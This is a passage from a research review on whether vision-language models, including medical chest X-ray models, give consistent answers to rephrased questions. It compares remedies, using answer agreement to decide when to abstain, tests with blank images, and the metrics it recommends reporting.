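On MIMIC-CXR, the number of flips fell from 23 to 7, a reduction of 69.6%. More than half of that relative improvement carried over to PadChest, where the flip rate fell by 42.6%. The change in margin fell by 80% on MIMIC-CXR and by 68% on PadChest.

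The exact PadChest figures are uncertain. Out of 250 questions, a flip rate of 7.8% would be 19.5 questions and an accuracy of 69.4% would be 173.5, so the "after" scores can't be simple counts over 250. The 158 MIMIC-CXR questions may be unusual, since the paper reports a flip rate of only 0.16% per rephrasing for the wider benchmark they come from.

The paper doesn't report a version trained on the same pairs with the accuracy term alone, so some of the gain may come from having more labelled questions. In preliminary tests, giving accuracy more weight reduced the gain in consistency, which suggests that the consistency term also contributes.

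The researchers placed the adapters in layers 15 to 19 because they had found an internal signal at layer 17 that was active when a question asked whether a finding was present and inactive when it asked to rule the finding out. When they reversed the change in this signal for the pleural effusion example, the answer went back to yes, and the margin recovered 28% of what it had lost. But adapters in layers 0 to 10 did better, cutting the average change in margin on the validation set from 1.87 to 0.26, compared with 0.38 for layers 15 to 19.

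### Cost, access and evidence

The last column of the table gives the best evidence that each method works on rephrasings or data not used to train or adjust the model.

| Method | Main cost | Access needed | Evidence beyond its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConClaT | Training on 1.6 million questions | Full control of training | CS(4) up 1.6 points on human rephrasings |
| Full pretraining | Large-scale pretraining, then 8 hours of fine-tuning on one GPU | Pretrained weights and labelled questions | Accuracy up 11.5 points on human rephrasings |
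| Word substitution | Substitution rules and training | A model built from modules | Consensus score up 0.4 points on human rephrasings |
| Test-time consistency | Rephrasings and up to four updates for every question | Weights during use | Accuracy between 1.1 points lower and 4.5 higher on the original wording |
| MedGemma adapters | Training 0.1% as many parameters on 500 labelled pairs | Weights and labelled pairs | Flip rate down from 13.6% to 7.8% on another X-ray collection |

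Pretraining had by far the largest effect on accuracy, and it also shortens later training. Jolly and Kapoor's pretrained LXMERT needed 8 hours of fine-tuning, while the version without pretraining needed 30. But pretraining itself takes time and compute, and current vision-language models are already pretrained, so it is no longer an additional remedy for them.

For a developer with an open model and one well-defined task, adapters look like the most practical choice. They take little compute to train and add no computation when the model answers a question, but the evidence covers only one model and yes/no questions. Test-time adjustment needs no labelled data, but it slows every answer and requires a person or a model to write the rephrasings.

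All of these methods change the model's weights, so someone who can only send questions to a closed commercial model can't use them. That person could instead ask the same question in three ways and take the most common answer. The test-time method starts with almost the same vote, but its paper doesn't compare the adjusted model with the vote alone, so it isn't clear how much the weight updates add.

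## Does a steady answer mean a correct one?

Answers that stay the same when a question is rephrased are more often correct than answers that change, as Rosenfeld and colleagues found. A user could therefore ask a question in several ways and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that they are correct. But a model can consistently give an answer that is wrong or unrelated to the image.

Disagreement is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If a question has one correct answer and a model gives different answers to two wordings, at least one of them is wrong. A model that disagrees with itself on 10% of pairs must therefore get at least 5% of its answers across all pairs wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because both answers can be wrong in the same way. It is still a useful sign when there are many possible wrong answers, since a model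 that is guessing is unlikely to repeat the same one. It is a weaker sign on yes/no questions, and it is unreliable when the model's mistake is systematic. *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) warns that measures based on agreement can give high confidence to wrong numbers that a model repeats.

### Using agreement to decide when to abstain

In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu used agreement to decide when a model should decline to answer. Their method needs only the model's answers:

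1. The model answers a question, such as "5" to "How many roses does the vase have?"
2. A separate question generator receives the image and the answer, and writes a new question, such as "how many roses are there?"
3. The model answers the new question.
4. A program repeats steps 2 and 3 and counts how many of up to five new answers match the first one.

This loop comes from Shah and colleagues' cycle-consistency training, but Khan and Fu run it while the model is in use and leave the model unchanged. They compare the new answers with the model's first answer because the correct answer is unknown, so a model that repeats a mistake five times gets a perfect score.

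The generator isn't given the original question, so many of its questions aren't rephrasings. For "What type of food are the people eating?" and the answer "big sandwich", it produced "what is the woman eating?" but also "why are the people hungry?". Khan and Fu argue that a new question doesn't have to mean the same as the original if it has the same answer. A wrong first answer can also mislead the generator. When they gave it a surfing photograph and the answer "unicorns", it produced "what animals are in the water?".

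*VL-Uncertainty* (2024) alters both the question and the image to detect answers that the image doesn't support. It got its best results when the rewording instructions explicitly required the same meaning. Close rephrasings therefore seem to work better than loose ones, though loose ones may also work.

Khan and Fu tested BLIP on VQA v2.0, OK-VQA and AdVQA, a dataset of questions people wrote to make VQA models fail. The last column gives the range that their published error rates imply.

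| Dataset | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when all five new answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2.0 | 83.7% | 91% to 92% |
| OK-VQA | 47.7% | 55% to 60% |
| AdVQA | 43.0% | 45% to 50% |

More consistent answers were more often correct on all three datasets, but at least half of the fully consistent answers on AdVQA were still wrong. The method also identified riskier questions for BLIP-2, an 11-billion-parameter model, using a much smaller generator.

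### Is agreement better than the model's own confidence?

Khan and Fu also combined agreement with BLIP's confidence in its first answer. They report that, at 80% accuracy on OK-VQA, BLIP could answer 25% of questions using confidence alone, and 44% of the questions for which all five new answers matched. Only about 40% of OK-VQA questions passed that agreement test, so the last column converts the 44% to a share of all questions.

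| Accuracy reached | Confidence alone: share of all questions answered | Full agreement plus confidence: share of passing questions answered | Full agreement plus confidence: share of all questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 19% | about 8% |
| 80% | 25% | 44% | about 18% |
| 70% | 40% | 65% | about 26% |
| 60% | 61% | 95% | about 38% |

At each level of accuracy, requiring full agreement reduced the number of questions BLIP could answer. Requiring fewer matches worked at best about as well as using confidence alone. If BLIP answered only the 40% of questions it was most confident about, it would be right 70% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% for the 40% with full agreement. Agreement is therefore mainly useful when a model's confidence isn't available.

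Agreement between repeated answers may also be more useful for newer models that write out their reasoning. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, drew ten answers to each question from Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3 models and measured agreement as the share that matched the most common answer. Without written reasoning, the probability a model assigned to its answer was often the best guide to whether the answer was right. With reasoning, this probability became a worse guide, even where accuracy improved, but agreement remained reliable.

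They argue that the reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before the model writes its answer, so the answer looks probable whether or not it is right. In one example, a model grew more confident in "3 inches" as its reasoning went on, although the correct answer was 2. All ten answers came from the same wording, so the study doesn't show whether rephrasing the question would work better than repeating it.

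### Did cycle consistency help models predict their own failures?

Shah and colleagues tested whether cycle-consistent training made the model's confidence more informative. In one test, they predicted that an answer was right if the model's confidence was above a threshold. In another, they trained a separate classifier to make this prediction from the image, question and answer. The table gives the F1 of these predictions before and after cycle-consistent training.

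| Model | Confidence threshold | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| Pythia | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.83 |

The training added only 0.01 to 0.02, while the classifier alone added 0.05 or 0.06 to the ordinary models. One of the figures listed for the retrained Pythia is also doubtful, because a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.81 give an F1 of 0.79, not the listed 0.77.

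Shah and colleagues don't state whether F1 measures success at spotting right answers or wrong ones. If it measures success at spotting right ones, the scores are unimpressive. BUTD answers about 65% of questions correctly, so marking every answer as right would give a precision of 0.65, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.79, which is higher than any score from a confidence threshold.

### PSF-Med: steady answers about chest X-rays

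The strongest evidence against relying on steady answers comes from medical models. For *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 19,748 questions about 5,534 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, the two collections also used to test the MedGemma adapters. GPT-4 wrote three to five paraphrases of each question, about 92,000 in all. A filter removed paraphrases whose embeddings were too far from the original's and those that reversed the question, such as "Is X absent?" for "Is there X?". People checked only a small sample.

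The table gives the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changed the model's answer between yes and no.

| Model | PadChest | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 26.8% | 9.3% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4% | 15.6% |
| CheXagent | 29.2% | 32.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 58.2% | 35.9% |
| RadFM | 58.0% | 55.1% |

The paper's conclusion gives a different range, 3% to 37% across nine models and three datasets, apparently from another version of the benchmark. These rates are per question. MedGemma-4B changed its answer on only 4.8% of individual paraphrases on MIMIC-CXR.

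MedGemma-27B looks the most dependable by flip rate alone. Sadanandan and Behzadan then replaced the X-rays with blank images in one test and with another patient's X-ray in another. The next table covers MIMIC-CXR questions about whether a finding is present. The blank-image flip rates come from a separate breakdown in the paper.

| Model | Flip rate, real X-ray | Flip rate, blank image | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
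|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 15.2% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 44.3% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 29.3% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B gave steadier answers with a blank image than MedGemma-4B did with the real X-ray. A blank image contains no evidence about the patient, so that steadiness can only come from the question and what the model learned in training. If a model has learned that the answer is usually no for a certain finding, it can answer no to every wording of the question without using the X-ray. A model can therefore have a low flip rate and poor visual grounding, meaning that its answers depend more on the question than on the image.

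This doesn't show that MedGemma-27B ignores X-rays. It was also the most accurate of the three models, at 74.8% on questions with verified labels. Even a perfect model might answer "no" for both a healthy chest and a blank image, so we should expect some unchanged answers. The three models also don't show a simple trade-off between steadiness and use of the image, since CheXagent flipped more often than MedGemma-4B and also kept more of its answers when the image was blank.

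Other results in the paper suggest that steady answers can also be better grounded in the image. In 200 PadChest cases where radiologists had marked the finding, the model's attention covered 14.2% of the marked area when its answers were steady and 8.4% when they flipped, though attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses in an image.

The researchers also found an internal feature of MedGemma-4B that was active for formal wordings such as "Is there evidence of X?" and nearly inactive for casual ones such as "Can you see X?". Switching it off cut the MIMIC-CXR flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The share of answers that stayed the same with a blank image also fell, from 66.4% to 63.1%, so the model relied slightly more on the image. Rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" instead cut the flip rate to 12.4%, and this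 needs no access to the model's internals.

### Can training for steadiness make grounding worse?

In *Consistent but Dangerous*, the same researchers sorted individual answers by whether they stayed the same under every paraphrase and whether they changed when the image was removed. They call an answer "Dangerous" if it stayed the same in both cases. The table shows how training MedGemma-4B to give the same answer to paraphrases affected its results on 98 MIMIC-CXR questions.

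| Version of MedGemma-4B | Flip rate | "Dangerous" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.9% | 25.5% |
| Adapters in five layers | 20.4% | 58.2% |
| Adapters in all layers | 4.1% | 78.6% |

The paper describes a training objective that rewards only agreement, and this kind of loss can make a model collapse to one answer. But a rise in "Dangerous" answers is partly due to how they are defined, because only steady answers can qualify. The paper reports a correlation of −0.89 between the flip rate and the "Dangerous" share across ten combinations of model and dataset, and the definition inflates this correlation too.

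A fairer comparison counts every answer that stayed the same without the image, whether or not it was steady. In the table's three versions, that share rose from 55% to 65% and then 81%, so the adapters did make the answers less dependent on the image. Across the ten combinations, the correlation between this share and the flip rate is −0.83, but it weakens to about −0.5 without two extreme cases.

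One of those cases is LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, where the flip rate was 1.5%, accuracy was 82.6% and 98.5% of answers were classed as "Dangerous". The correct answer to 81% of the PadChest questions is yes, so always answering yes would have been almost as accurate. *PSF-Med* reports a flip rate of 58.2% for LLaVA-Rad on questions from the same collection, which is hard to reconcile with 1.5%. The two papers used different sets of questions and read the answers differently. *PSF-Med* looked for words such as "yes" and "absent", while *Consistent but Dangerous* compared the probabilities of yes and no.

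An answer that depends on the image isn't necessarily right either. On PadChest, the untrained MedGemma-4B was right on 96.2% of its "Dangerous" answers, which were steady but didn't depend on the image, and on only 6.2% of the steady answers that did. When the correct answer is usually yes and a model would say yes without the image, an X-ray that changes its answer to no will usually make it wrong.

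Challenging an answer doesn't show whether it came from the image, either. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave a leading vision-language model 60 image-based questions from the Italian medical licensing exam. It reliably answered 38 of them correctly both with the image and with a blank one. When they asked it whether it was sure, it changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. When they claimed that three specialists disagreed, it changed 94.4% and 98.1%, respectively. Overall, the model was no more likely to keep its answers with the real image than with the blank one.

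### Which measures tell the models apart?

Suppose four models each answer 100 questions, each worded four ways. Two are steady and give the same answer to all four wordings of every question. The third, which is unsteady but mostly right, answers all four wordings correctly for 20 questions and three of the four for the other 80. The fourth, which is unsteady and mostly wrong, answers only one of the four wordings correctly for 80 questions and gives the same wrong answer to all four wordings of the other 20.

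| Model | Accuracy | Questions with at least one flip | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, mostly right | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Steady, mostly wrong | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Unsteady, mostly right | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Unsteady, mostly wrong | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Accuracy shows whether a model is mostly right, and the flip rate shows whether its answers are steady, so the two together distinguish all four models. CS(4) credits a question only if all four answers are right. It identifies the best model but gives the same score to one that is steadily wrong and one that is usually right but unsteady.

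None of these measures shows whether a model uses the image. Suppose two models answer 100 yes/no questions about X-rays, and the correct answer is yes for 81 of them. One model always answers yes. The other uses the X-rays but makes some mistakes, and it answers yes when it has no image. Both models give the same answer to all four wordings of each question.

| Measure | Always "yes" | Reads the X-ray |
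|---|---|---|
| Right when the answer is yes | 81 of 81 | 71 of 81 |
| Right when the answer is no | 0 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 81% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 0% |
| CS(4) | 81% | 81% |
| Accuracy with yes and no weighted equally | 50% | 70% |
| Answers that change without the image | 0% | 20% |

Accuracy, the flip rate and CS(4) are the same for both models. A tester can tell them apart only by looking at the yes and no questions separately, weighting the two equally or removing the image. The model that uses the X-rays keeps 80% of its answers without them, so a high share of unchanged answers isn't enough to show that a model ignores the images. The tester has to compare that share with how often the correct answers differ from what a model would guess.

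A test of rephrasing should therefore report these figures together:

- accuracy on the original questions and on the rephrasings, with yes and no weighted equally for yes/no questions;
- the flip rate per rephrasing and per question, with the number of rephrasings;
- the consensus score for every group size, if the questions come in groups;
- accuracy without the image, and the share of answers that change when it is removed.

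Testing a model without the image requires only one extra answer per question. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) also tests models with blank images, images with shuffled pixels and similar images chosen to be hard to tell apart. A similar image with a different correct answer is the most demanding check, because a model that uses the image properly should change its answer. VQA v2.0 already contains many such pairs, so researchers could reword the question for both images and count how often a model answers every wording correctly for each image.
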